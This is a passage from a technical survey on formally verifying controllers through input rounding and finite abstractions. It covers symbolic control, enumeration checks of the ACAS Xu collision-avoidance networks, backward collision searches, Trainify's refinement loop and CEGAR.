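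This layout works for returning to a target but can be wrong for other purposes. With the 41 cells, an obstacle 300 meters away would fall in a cell about 175 meters wide, which would probably be a mixed cell. Proving that the system never hits the obstacle requires fine cells around the obstacle's edge. Uncertainty about the system can also reverse the pattern. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) finds that the layout that requires the least data then has cells that become narrower toward the edges of the range. If the factor 3 could be anything from 2.9 to 3.1, a cell from 0 to 2 spreads to a length of 6.2, but a cell from 6 to 8 spreads to 7.4, so the outer cell has to start narrower to spread to the same length.

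Where the rounding happens also matters. Fu gives an example with an unstable eigenvalue of 2. If the controller computes its action from exact measurements and rounds only the result, each level can be three times the one before. If the sensor rounds the measurement, each level can be only about 1.22 times the one before, so covering the same range takes more than five times as many levels.

### Building the controller from a finite model

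Stability concerns a single target, but other specifications require more, such as "reach the loading bay without touching an obstacle" or "alternate between two motions". Symbolic control handles these by replacing the continuous system with a finite model, whose abstract states are the symbols, and computing a controller on that model. Engineers call the controller *correct by construction* because the computation that produces it also proves that it meets the specification.

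Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, use a finite model that stays within a chosen error ε of the real system. Their criterion, *approximate bisimulation*, relaxes the bisimulation that reinforcement learning researchers use to merge states. It pairs real states with model states that are at most ε apart. For every move of the real system, the model must have a move that leads to another such pair, and the real system must match every move of the model in the same way. Because the matching works both ways, if a search finds no controller for the model, then none exists for the real system, up to the error ε.

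Their example is a damped pendulum, driven by a motor, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, each between −1 and 1. The construction has four steps:

1. Place a grid over the states, with spacing η = 0.4. This gives 5 × 5 = 25 abstract states.
2. Round the motor's torque to multiples of μ = 0.00015, and hold each torque for τ = 2 seconds.
3. From every grid point, calculate where each torque takes the pendulum in two seconds, and draw an arrow to any grid point within η/2 of the result.
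4. Search the resulting graph for a path that meets the specification.

The model is accurate to within ε if

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε.

The first term is what remains, after τ seconds, of a gap that started at ε. The second comes from rounding the torque, and the third from rounding the state to the grid. For ε = 0.25 they are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2, a total just under 0.25. Since the gap after each step is still at most 0.25, errors don't build up. Pola and colleagues used the model to make the pendulum alternate between a small swing and a larger one. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.25 at each two-second mark, but it does not cover the time in between. To keep the real angle below 0.9 at those marks, a designer would have to keep the model's angle below 0.65.

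The first term can shrink only if two copies of the system that start in different states and receive the same actions draw closer together. This is a strong form of stability, and the pendulum's friction ensures it. Pola and colleagues prove that the unstable system dx/dt = x has no such model, even with a countably infinite set of abstract states. Some abstract state must stand for two different starting points, which move apart exponentially until no single abstract state can be within ε of both.

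An over-approximation can handle unstable systems. The designer needs only a growth bound, which limits how far apart two states in the same cell can be after one step under the same action. The model then lists every cell that the real system might enter. *CSymPlan* (2026), which applies the method to robot arms with many joints, states two conditions for the guarantee to carry over to the real system. Any action that the model allows in a cell must be possible from every real state in that cell, and every cell that the real system can reach must be listed in the model as a successor. These conditions underlie the feedback refinement relation of Reissig, Weber and Rungger, which lets the controller run on coarse readings alone. In the small example of the four-row table, the model allows all four cells as successors of each cell, so it cannot be used to predict where x goes next, but it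 is enough to prove that x stays in range.

To find a controller that reaches a goal, the computer works backward. It first marks the cells that lie entirely inside the goal and rules out any cell that touches an obstacle. It then repeatedly marks each cell that has an action whose possible successors are all marked, and records that action. When it can mark no more cells, the recorded actions form a lookup table from cells to actions. Following the table from any marked cell leads to the goal in a finite number of steps.

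A cell may be unmarked because no controller can reach the goal safely from it, or because the grid is too coarse to show that one can. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) gives an algorithm that can tell some of these cases apart. If the list of actions is finite, the algorithm also identifies states from which no controller can reach the goal safely, which ROCS 2.0, an established tool for symbolic control, does not do.

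All of this depends on a correct model of the system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes why it is hard to build a finite model from measurements when the system's equations are unknown. The conditions that link the model to the real system contain those equations, so methods based on samples can offer a guarantee only at some level of confidence.

### The number of cells

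The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with any grid. The finite model grows faster still, because it has to record which cells can follow which. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, built finite models of a car, all with a grid spacing of 0.2:

| State variables | Pairs of cell and action | Memory for the model |
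|---|---|---|
| Position, angle | 451,584 | 135 MB |
| Position, angle, speed | 4,967,424 | 5.6 GB |
| Position, angle, speed, turn rate | 30,735,936 | 364 GB |

The last model has five variables, because position counts as two. It was already too large for the machines used, which had 100 GB of RAM.

Well-chosen cell shapes can reduce the number of cells needed, but only up to a point. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats a finite model as a lossy compression of the system's trajectories, the paths its state takes over time, and derives a lower bound on the average squared error. For N cells and n state variables, this bound falls only in proportion to N^(−2/n), so halving the typical error takes 2^n times as many cells. That is 32 times as many for five variables and about a million times as many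 for twenty.

The bound also rises with the complexity of the system's motion. One example is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Each step doubles any initial uncertainty, so predicting one step further with the same accuracy takes about twice as many cells, or one more bit. The data-rate theorem gives the same figure, one bit per step, for a system that doubles its state. The bound covers only systems without a controller or random disturbances, and it concerns average error, whereas a safety proof has to cover the worst case.

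### Storing and learning the controllers with neural networks

Majumdar and colleagues used neural networks to compress the finite model. They trained each network on every entry in the model rather than a sample, measured its largest error over all the entries, and widened each prediction by that amount. The compressed model therefore still includes every transition in the original. For all of the cars, the networks took up 488 kilobytes. Compressing the five-variable model took about 50 hours, and computing a controller from it took another five.

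Widening the predictions keeps the method sound, but it also adds many transitions that the original model lacks, so the method can fail to find a controller that exists. A second design, with larger networks of up to 33 megabytes, reduced the average mismatch with the original forward model from 59 percent to 3 percent.

The finished controller's lookup table can also be too large for a small onboard computer. On a finer grid, the table for the five-variable car took 47 gigabytes. Majumdar and colleagues trained a 1.5-megabyte network to choose an action for each cell, then checked its choice against the table in every cell. It chose an invalid action in about 0.45 percent of them. They stored valid actions for those cells in a separate list, which overrides the network. Because the check covers every input the network can receive, the network and the list together keep the original guarantee.

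Compression still requires someone to compute the full controller first. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (Van der Velden, 2020) trains the network directly, alternating between reinforcement learning and verification on a finite model. The thesis applies this method to models of a rocket, a voltage converter and a unicycle. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) favors avoiding the finite model where possible and instead training a network to learn a certificate, a function of the state with properties that imply the specification. This may avoid the explosion in the number of cells, but someone must then prove that the certificate has those properties over a continuous range of states.

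More recent controllers combine learning with very coarse inputs. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses networks that convert exactly into logic circuits, so engineers can repair a faulty decision by patching one part of the circuit. The paper cites experiments by Kresse and Lampert in which such controllers performed about as well as conventional networks on standard tasks, including controlling a simulated humanoid, even though their inputs were strongly rounded. The rounding also makes the closed loop easier to verify.

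## Rounding a network's inputs and testing every case

In symbolic control, engineers build the controller on a grid from the start. They can also add a rounding step in front of a neural network that is already trained. The main test case for this approach is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take in a few numbers describing two aircraft and output one of five instructions.

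### A decision table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to replace TCAS. TCAS was designed in the 1970s and became mandatory on large passenger aircraft. The airliner version of ACAS X, called ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu can also order turns. Engineers call these instructions advisories. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft.

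The designers of ACAS X treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The main aim is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A lesser aim is to disturb the pilot as little as possible. A computer calculates the expected reward of every advisory at each point on a grid of situations and stores these scores in a table. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the highest score. A wrong entry could steer the aircraft toward the intruder (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026), which can be worse than giving no advice.

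The table for ACAS Xu took up two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed training neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each pairing of the previous advisory (five possibilities) with the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network has six layers of 50 units and takes the five remaining inputs. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no action needed), weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second).

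The training data covered only the grid points, so nobody could be sure what the networks would do between them. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote a list of safety properties. One requires the network to order a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The list became a standard benchmark for tools that verify neural networks.

### Rounding to the table's own grid

Jia and Rinard noticed that a network trained on a grid can also be run on a grid. Their method has three steps:

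1. Take the trained network f and put a rounding layer q in front of it, which moves each input to the nearest value in the original table.
2. Make sure that q leaves every grid point where it is, so that q(x) = x there. The network then gives the same scores at these points as before, and needs no retraining.
3. To check a property, run the network on every grid point that the property covers.

In flight, the rounded system uses the scores of the nearest grid point instead of the network's interpolation. The rounding layer adds about 2 percent to the running time.

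| Input | Values on the grid |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 32, unevenly spaced |
| Direction of the intruder | 41, 9 degrees apart |
| Heading of the intruder | 41, 9 degrees apart |
| Speed of the ownship | 4 |
| Speed of the intruder | 4 |

One network therefore has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. The other two quantities, the previous advisory and the time to equal altitude, only determine which network runs. With the five advisories and seven times on Jia and Rinard's grid, a complete system would have 35 networks and about 30 million cases.

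Jia and Rinard trained two versions of one network, a small one with five hidden layers of 50 units and a large one with seven layers of 100. They tested the property that usually takes verifiers longest, which requires "strong left" when a nearby intruder is coming almost head-on, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". They ran enumeration on one processor core and compared it with ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes the network's internal calculations, running on several cores.

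| Check | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, one property (60 cases) | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 cases | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

For this property, enumeration was about 300 times as fast as ReluVal on the small network and about 85,000 times as fast on the large one. Running all the cases once is enough to check any number of such properties. But enumeration checks only f(q(x)), so its proof does not apply to an aircraft that flies without the rounding layer. ReluVal considers every real-valued input in the property's range, so its result holds for the original network. Jia and Rinard do not state whether the two networks satisfied the property.

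The 60 cases are the grid points inside the property's limits, but a tester also needs some points just outside them. For example, an intruder direction of −0.4 radians is within the limits but rounds to −0.47, which is outside them. Including this third direction raises the number of cases to 90. The extra runs take almost no time, and without them the check would be unsound at the edge of the range.

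Enumeration also accounts for arithmetic errors that many verifiers don't model accurately. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every multiplication and addition in a network can be slightly off. Verifiers that model these errors poorly may pass a network that narrowly violates a property on real hardware, or report a violation that never happens, as the early verifier Reluplex occasionally did. A tester who enumerates runs the actual program, so the outputs already include the hardware's errors. For the same reason, the method works for any network architecture. But the tester has to use the software and hardware that will fly, or an accurate simulation of them, because another chip may add the same numbers in a different order.

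The large network gave the same advisory as the table at 98.54 percent of the grid points, and the small one at 96.87 percent. Jia and Rinard consider this accurate enough for practical use, although even the large network differs from the table at about 12,600 points. These figures measure the accuracy lost by compressing the table into a network, but not the effect of rounding, which changes nothing at the grid points. For evidence on rounding, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which the nearest grid point in the table gave effective advice. They also could not test the original networks this way. The training data was unavailable for regulatory reasons, so they trained their own networks with a modified version of HorizontalCAS, an open-source system of the same kind.

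### From single decisions to whole encounters

Each property on the list covers a single run of the network, but the system issues a new advisory every second, and an encounter can last more than two minutes. A network that satisfies every property can therefore still cause a collision in the closed loop.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, trained networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They divided its situations into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory the network might give within each cell. They marked all cells in which an encounter could begin, 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. They then moved forward one second at a time, marking every cell the aircraft could enter next under any of those advisories. At the end, no marked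 cell contained a near collision, so the system was safe under their assumptions about how hard pilots accelerate.

The guarantee no longer held once pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. A pilot told to descend below an intruder might climb for three seconds first and end up above it. The system would then reverse its advice and order a climb just as the pilot began to descend, and this could repeat until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer found that limiting the system to one reversal restored the guarantee.

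In this method only the checking tool uses cells, and the network still receives exact inputs. Finding the possible advisories therefore took 32.8 million verifier queries and 175 processor-hours. If the network had a rounding layer that matched the cells, running it once per cell would have been enough.

### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined rounding with a closed-loop check of the original 45 networks. Their assumptions favor the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They round the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft instead of the distance and angles that the networks receive. With positions and velocities as coordinates, one second of flight under a given advisory is a linear transformation,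 which a computer can reverse exactly. The search has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into pieces. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 relative positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. Multiplying by 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion gives 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
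3. Run the networks on every cell in that region, and keep the cells where they issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none are left, the system can never reach that collision. If the search arrives at aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

Searching backward saves work because the collisions all lie within a circle with a radius of 500 feet, while encounters can begin anywhere around a circle more than a hundred times as wide.

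A collision found this way occurs in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay the same starting position on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the cells smaller and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original. A safety proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original.

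The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision, and aircraft using the original networks collided too. In one case, an ownship flying at about 68 knots had already left the path of an intruder approaching from behind at about 650 knots. The system ordered a series of right turns that brought the ownship back into the intruder's path, and after about a minute the two were 254 feet apart. They would not have collided if the system had done nothing. In another case, the ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to escape. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though the networks would probably need retraining.

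A third collision probably came from how the networks represent direction. An intruder directly behind the ownship can be at −180 or +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the input range. As the intruder crossed this line, a few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right. A tester could look for this fault by enumeration, comparing the advisories at the two values, which are both in Jia and Rinard's grid and should give the same result. But only a closed-loop check shows that the jump can end in a collision.

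Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system never collides if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof needed smaller cells and took 32 minutes to check 3.7 million cases. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system.

Random simulation missed much of what the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. With aircraft at different altitudes, most batches contained none. In the same-altitude simulations, the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

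Rounding also saves computing time. Bak and Tran report that an earlier closed-loop analysis of HorizontalCAS, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), needed 227 processor-hours with both speeds fixed. At the same speeds, they proved their rounded system safe in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors. That is at most about 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure, even though their networks were larger. However, the earlier method could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran assumed would not occur.

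The collisions concern a compressed early prototype of ACAS Xu, and the search doesn't establish whether the table had the same faults before compression.

### Checking the table itself

Jeannin and colleagues examined a version of the ACAS Xa table directly. Its grid has 187 relative speeds, 37 angles, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 differences in altitude and 33 states of the previous advisory, which makes 648,591,384,375 points. They could not feasibly follow every possible future from each point, so they found a condition that covers the whole future and that a computer can check with simple arithmetic.

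When the system tells a descending pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, for example, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity until reaching that rate. The lowest path that a complying pilot can fly is therefore a parabola followed by a straight line. The zone of a near collision is a disk 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet thick that moves along this path. An intruder that always stays below or to the side of the disk is safe, because the pilot can only be on the path or above it. The positions where this holds form the advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove that no near collision can occur if the system issues each advisory only inside its safe region, however often it changes its advice.

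This theorem lets a tester answer a closed-loop question by checking single decisions, namely whether the table's advisory at each grid point lies in its safe region. With a pilot delay of three seconds, at 97.7 percent of the points either the table's advisory passed this check or no advisory was provably safe. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed although another would have passed.

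A second comparison assumed that pilots respond immediately, and 2.4 percent of the points failed. In one of those cases, the ownship was climbing and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, was descending. They would have passed each other safely, but the table's instruction for the ownship to stop climbing put them on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve it.

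Many of the failures in both comparisons were false alarms, because the test assumed that the pilot would follow the advisory forever. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin and colleagues also accepted an advisory if a later one could still prevent the collision. Failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration of the pilot. The comparisons took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

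Both studies checked only the grid points, but the real system interpolates between them, which can produce advisories that appear at neither neighboring point. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 6, so the system issues "level off". A rounding layer would remove this problem because the system would issue one known advisory throughout each cell. The tester would still have to show that the advisory is safe everywhere in the cell, including at its edges, where the aircraft may be closer together than at the grid point.

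### Which systems suit enumeration

Jia and Rinard recommend enumeration for any deterministic program with few inputs, provided that the application tolerates rounding and running every case takes an acceptable amount of time. Many controllers that work from a few measurements qualify, unlike systems that take images or text. A program with a small memory can also be enumerated if the tester treats the memory as an input. In ACAS Xu, for example, including the previous advisory multiplies the number of cases by five.

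ACAS Xu is near the limit of what can be tested case by case. If a network also had to consider a second intruder, with its own distance, direction, heading and speed, the number of cases would grow by a factor of 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 = 215,168. Running them all would take about two days at the speed Jia and Rinard measured for their large network. With a third intruder, it would take more than a thousand years.

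Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed the closed-loop problem as a benchmark for verification tools. Bak's *CAREER* project, which began in August 2023, aims to make input rounding practical for closed-loop checks of networks with few inputs. It also explores more compact ways to store the irregular sets of states that a search produces.

More recent work addresses gaps in the proofs. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) deals with guarantees that cover unlimited time and still hold when the controller computes with finite precision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to the safe regions of ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues had described each region both by a statement about all future moments, which is easier to use in a safety proof, and by an explicit formula, which is easier to compare with the table.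 The paper shows how to carry the safety proof over from the statement to the formula without redoing the whole proof.

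## Training on abstract states and refining them after failed checks

Jia and Rinard add rounding to a network after it has been trained, so the rounding does not affect its weights. A designer can instead add the coarsening map before training begins. The network then learns one action for each cell from experience with many states in that cell. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that trains a network on cells, checks the closed loop, splits the cells where the check fails, and trains again.

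### Training, checking and splitting

Their running example is mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. It first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and the policy decides how hard to accelerate to the left or right. Trainify repeats five steps:

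1. *Divide.* The tool cuts the range of each variable into equal intervals, which divides the state space into boxes. One box might contain every car with a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02.
2. *Train.* At each moment, the tool finds the box that contains the car and gives the network that box's lower and upper bounds, here 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. The network's action then moves the real car from its exact position. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same.
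3. *Build a graph.* For each box that the car can reach, the tool runs the network once and calculates where its action could take the car from anywhere in the box. It draws an arrow to every box that overlaps this region.
4. *Check.* A model checker, which is a program that searches such a graph exhaustively, tests the specifications.
5. *Split.* If a specification fails, the model checker returns the boxes where it fails. The tool cuts them in half and goes back to the second step.

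Suppose the network accelerates to the right by 0.001 in the box above. The car's next position is p + v, and its next velocity is

v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where the last term is the pull of gravity on the slope. The tool looks for the smallest and largest value of each expression over the whole box. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. (The paper prints a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not follow from its formula.) On an even grid, this region overlaps four boxes: the original one, its neighbor to the right, and the two boxes below them, where velocities are negative.

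Because the graph is finite, specifications can cover runs of unlimited length. One specification for mountain car requires the car to eventually pass position 0.45, at the hilltop, on every run. Another requires the car's velocity to be above 0.02 whenever the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2.

### Why a pass is reliable and a failure may not be

The network takes the same action throughout a box, so its output is a constant when the tool calculates the next region. This calculation uses the physics of the car but none of the network's weights. The tool therefore treats the network as a black box and only has to run it, whatever its size or architecture.

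The graph is an over-approximation, meaning that every real run has a matching path through it. The check is therefore sound, because a specification that holds on all paths also holds on all real runs. This argument works only for specifications about every run. A statement such as "There is some way to reach the hilltop" could be true in the graph and false in reality, and Trainify's specification language excludes such statements. The argument also assumes that the tool finds the true smallest and largest values in each box. Trainify uses SciPy, a general-purpose numerical library, for this, and general-purpose optimizers can miss the extremes of a nonlinear function. The graph could then lack an arrow for a transition that really happens.

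False alarms arise because the graph has paths that no real car follows. In the example, a car at position 0.05 with velocity 0.01 is still in the same box one step later, so the box has an arrow to itself. The model checker can follow this arrow forever and then report a run in which the car never reaches the hilltop. But gravity is stronger than the engine everywhere in this box and reduces the velocity by at least 0.001 per step. Within 19 steps, any real car has either left the box through its right side or started to roll back. A reported failure that matches no real run is a *spurious counterexample*.

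### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

The idea of using counterexamples to decide where a model needs more detail comes from research on checking chips and programs. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gave the method its name, usually shortened to CEGAR. The paper built on earlier work by Kurshan, whose method began with the few parts of a design closest to the specification and let all other parts behave arbitrarily. Whenever a counterexample was spurious, his method added more parts to the model.

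Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Suppose a model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", and the specification is that the light always turns red again. Since yellow follows green, the model includes a step from "go" to itself, so its light can stay there forever. CEGAR replays this counterexample on the real light, finds the point where no real state can continue it, and splits the merged state there. Once green and yellow are separate, the check passes. If a replay succeeds, the error is real and the program reports it.

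A merged state can usually be split in many ways. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so their program looks for a reasonably good one instead. They also guarantee that, for an important class of specifications, the loop ends with either a proof or a real error. They applied the program to a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which are one-bit memory elements. Two other model checkers could not handle the design, but theirs found a subtle error after three refinements. Later tools apply the same loop to neural networks. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes tools that merge a network's units, rather than its inputs, and refine the smaller network after each spurious counterexample.

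Trainify changes the method by not replaying counterexamples. A box that fails may contain only states that the car never reaches, but it is hard to trace the box back to a real starting point, so Trainify splits every box that fails. This adds rounds of training, but Jin and colleagues note that the finer boxes also improve performance.

Second, splitting changes the system as well as the model. In CEGAR the chip stays the same, so a real error ends the search. In Trainify the network retrains on the new boxes and can learn two actions where it previously had to take one. Splitting can therefore repair a real failure. But the new network may fail where the old one passed, so the tool must rebuild and recheck the graph after each retraining. The loop may never end. For example, if no policy can meet the specification, Trainify will keep splitting boxes.

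Halving a box along all n variables produces 2^n smaller boxes, which is 4,096 for twelve variables. Trainify therefore splits only along the variables that appear in the specification. Only position appears in the hilltop specification, so the example box is split into one with positions from 0 to 0.1 and one with positions from 0.1 to 0.2, both with the full range of velocities.

This rule uses fewer boxes but can miss the cause of a false alarm. Splitting by position never removes the arrow from the box to itself, whichever way the network accelerates. Every slice, however thin, contains stationary cars, whose position stays the same in the next step, and fast cars, whose velocity stays positive. The tool calculates the ranges of position and velocity separately, so the next region always overlaps the slice. Removing the arrow requires narrower velocity intervals.

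### Results on small control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard tasks with two to four variables each. All 16 combinations of task, network and specification passed the check. For comparison, they trained conventional networks on exact states and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes a set containing every state that a network-controlled system can reach. Verisig verified 8 of the 16 cases, and its result was inconclusive in two. The other six had specifications that Verisig does not support, so these counts overstate the difference between the two methods.

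Simulations of the conventional networks produced violations in three of the eight cases. These were the two where Verisig had no verdict and cart-pole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Simulations of the networks trained on boxes produced no violations.

The checking times show the advantage of treating the network as a black box. In the table, B1 is a simple two-variable system, and Tora is a cart attached to a spring, with a rotating arm inside the cart. Each tool checked a network trained in a different way.

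| Specification | Hidden layers × units | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s |
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89 s | 5 s |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 66 s | 28 s |
| Tora stays in range for a set time | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| Tora stays in range for a set time | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

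Larger networks greatly increased Verisig's times but hardly affected Trainify's. On B1, however, Verisig was faster with both networks.

Training on boxes changed the reward little on these tasks. In ten comparisons, each averaged over 100 runs, the networks trained on boxes earned more reward than the conventional ones in four, the same in four and less in two, and the differences were small. When Jin and colleagues added random errors to the states, the reward of the networks trained on boxes fell more slowly, because an error that leaves the state in its box has no effect.

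An earlier paper from the same group shows the method's limits more clearly. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), Jin, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on fixed grids without refinement. Three grids of different fineness produced almost the same reward on a pendulum task, but coarser grids clearly reduced the reward on mountain car and cart-pole.

The number of boxes also varied widely. The pendulum check covered 1,100 boxes in two seconds, and the mountain car check covered 1.3 million in 19 minutes. The checks of cart-pole and of a platoon of four cars, which has seven variables, stopped at a limit of ten million boxes after about four and six hours, respectively. They had found no violation by then, but the remaining boxes could still contain one.

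Even the finished proofs cover only a small range of starting states. The pendulum task normally starts from a random position, but the proof assumes that the angle and speed both start between 0 and 0.01. The mountain car proof assumes that the car starts at rest between positions −0.5001 and −0.5.

Cart-pole also shows how much a verdict can depend on the exact limit in the specification. The pole had to stay within π/15 (about 0.209) radians of upright, and networks trained on three different grids all failed this check. When Jin and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.22 radians, two of the three passed. They do not determine whether the original failures were real or spurious. Of the two networks that passed, the one with finer velocity intervals had the smaller graph, with 350,000 boxes compared with 510,000. This is probably because narrower intervals leave less room for the over-approximation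 to spread to neighboring boxes.

Both papers assume that the designer knows the system's equations and that each action has exactly one outcome in each state. The earlier paper's method can allow for some error by widening the region of possible next states before drawing the arrows. Allowing errors of up to 0.0001 in the mountain car's position tripled the number of boxes to 3.9 million.

### A linear rule for each cell

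If the right action changes gradually with the state, a policy with one action per cell needs many cells to follow it. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, let the action vary within a cell according to a simple formula. Their network receives the cell's bounds, as in Trainify, but it outputs the coefficients of the formula

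a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ,

which then computes the action a from the exact state. In an example with two variables and four cells, the formula for the cell where both variables lie between −2 and 0 is roughly a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂. After training, a designer can run the network once per cell, write down the formulas, and check those instead of the network.

Tian and colleagues increased the number of cells until the trained policy reached a preset reward. Linear rules needed far fewer cells than constant actions:

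| Task | Variables | Cells with one action each | Cells with a linear rule each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

With only one cell, the network always receives the same bounds, so it outputs the same coefficients. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, therefore flies on three fixed linear formulas, one for each control input, and no coarsening remains in the policy. This suggests that the task is easier than its twelve variables imply.

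With linear rules, the policy no longer has the form f(q(x)), because the action also depends on the exact state within a cell. Running each cell once therefore doesn't cover all behavior, and a small sensor error changes the action slightly even in the middle of a cell. In tests with random errors, these policies were about as robust as conventional networks, whereas Trainify's had been more robust.

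To check the closed loop, Tian and colleagues use Flow*, a tool that encloses the reachable states of systems that switch between known formulas. Such tools cannot handle an ordinary network directly, so other methods must first approximate it, which adds error at every step. The new method verified all 26 test cases. Polar, a tool for conventional networks, verified 20, and Verisig 2.0 verified 9, although it does not support the type of unit in 12 of the networks. For the quadrotor, the new method covered 15 control steps in 18 minutes, while the other two tools completed only two steps before running out of time at two hours. Unlike a check on a finite graph, which can cover unlimited time, each of these results covers a limited number of steps.

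### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose their actions randomly, for example braking with probability 0.9 and coasting otherwise. Randomness helps a learner explore and can make a policy less predictable to an opponent. The natural specification for such a policy is a limit on the probability that it fails within a certain number of steps.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate upper bounds on this probability for conventional networks. Such a network gives slightly different action probabilities at every point of a cell, so the checker has to use a range for each action and assume the worst value in it. These ranges quickly make a bound useless. If the probability of braking in a cell ranges from 0.9 to 0.99, and a single failure to brake causes a crash, then the probability of a crash over seven steps is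 between 7 and 52 percent, and a sound checker has to report 52. Bacci and Parker therefore split each cell until the range for every action is narrower than a chosen threshold.

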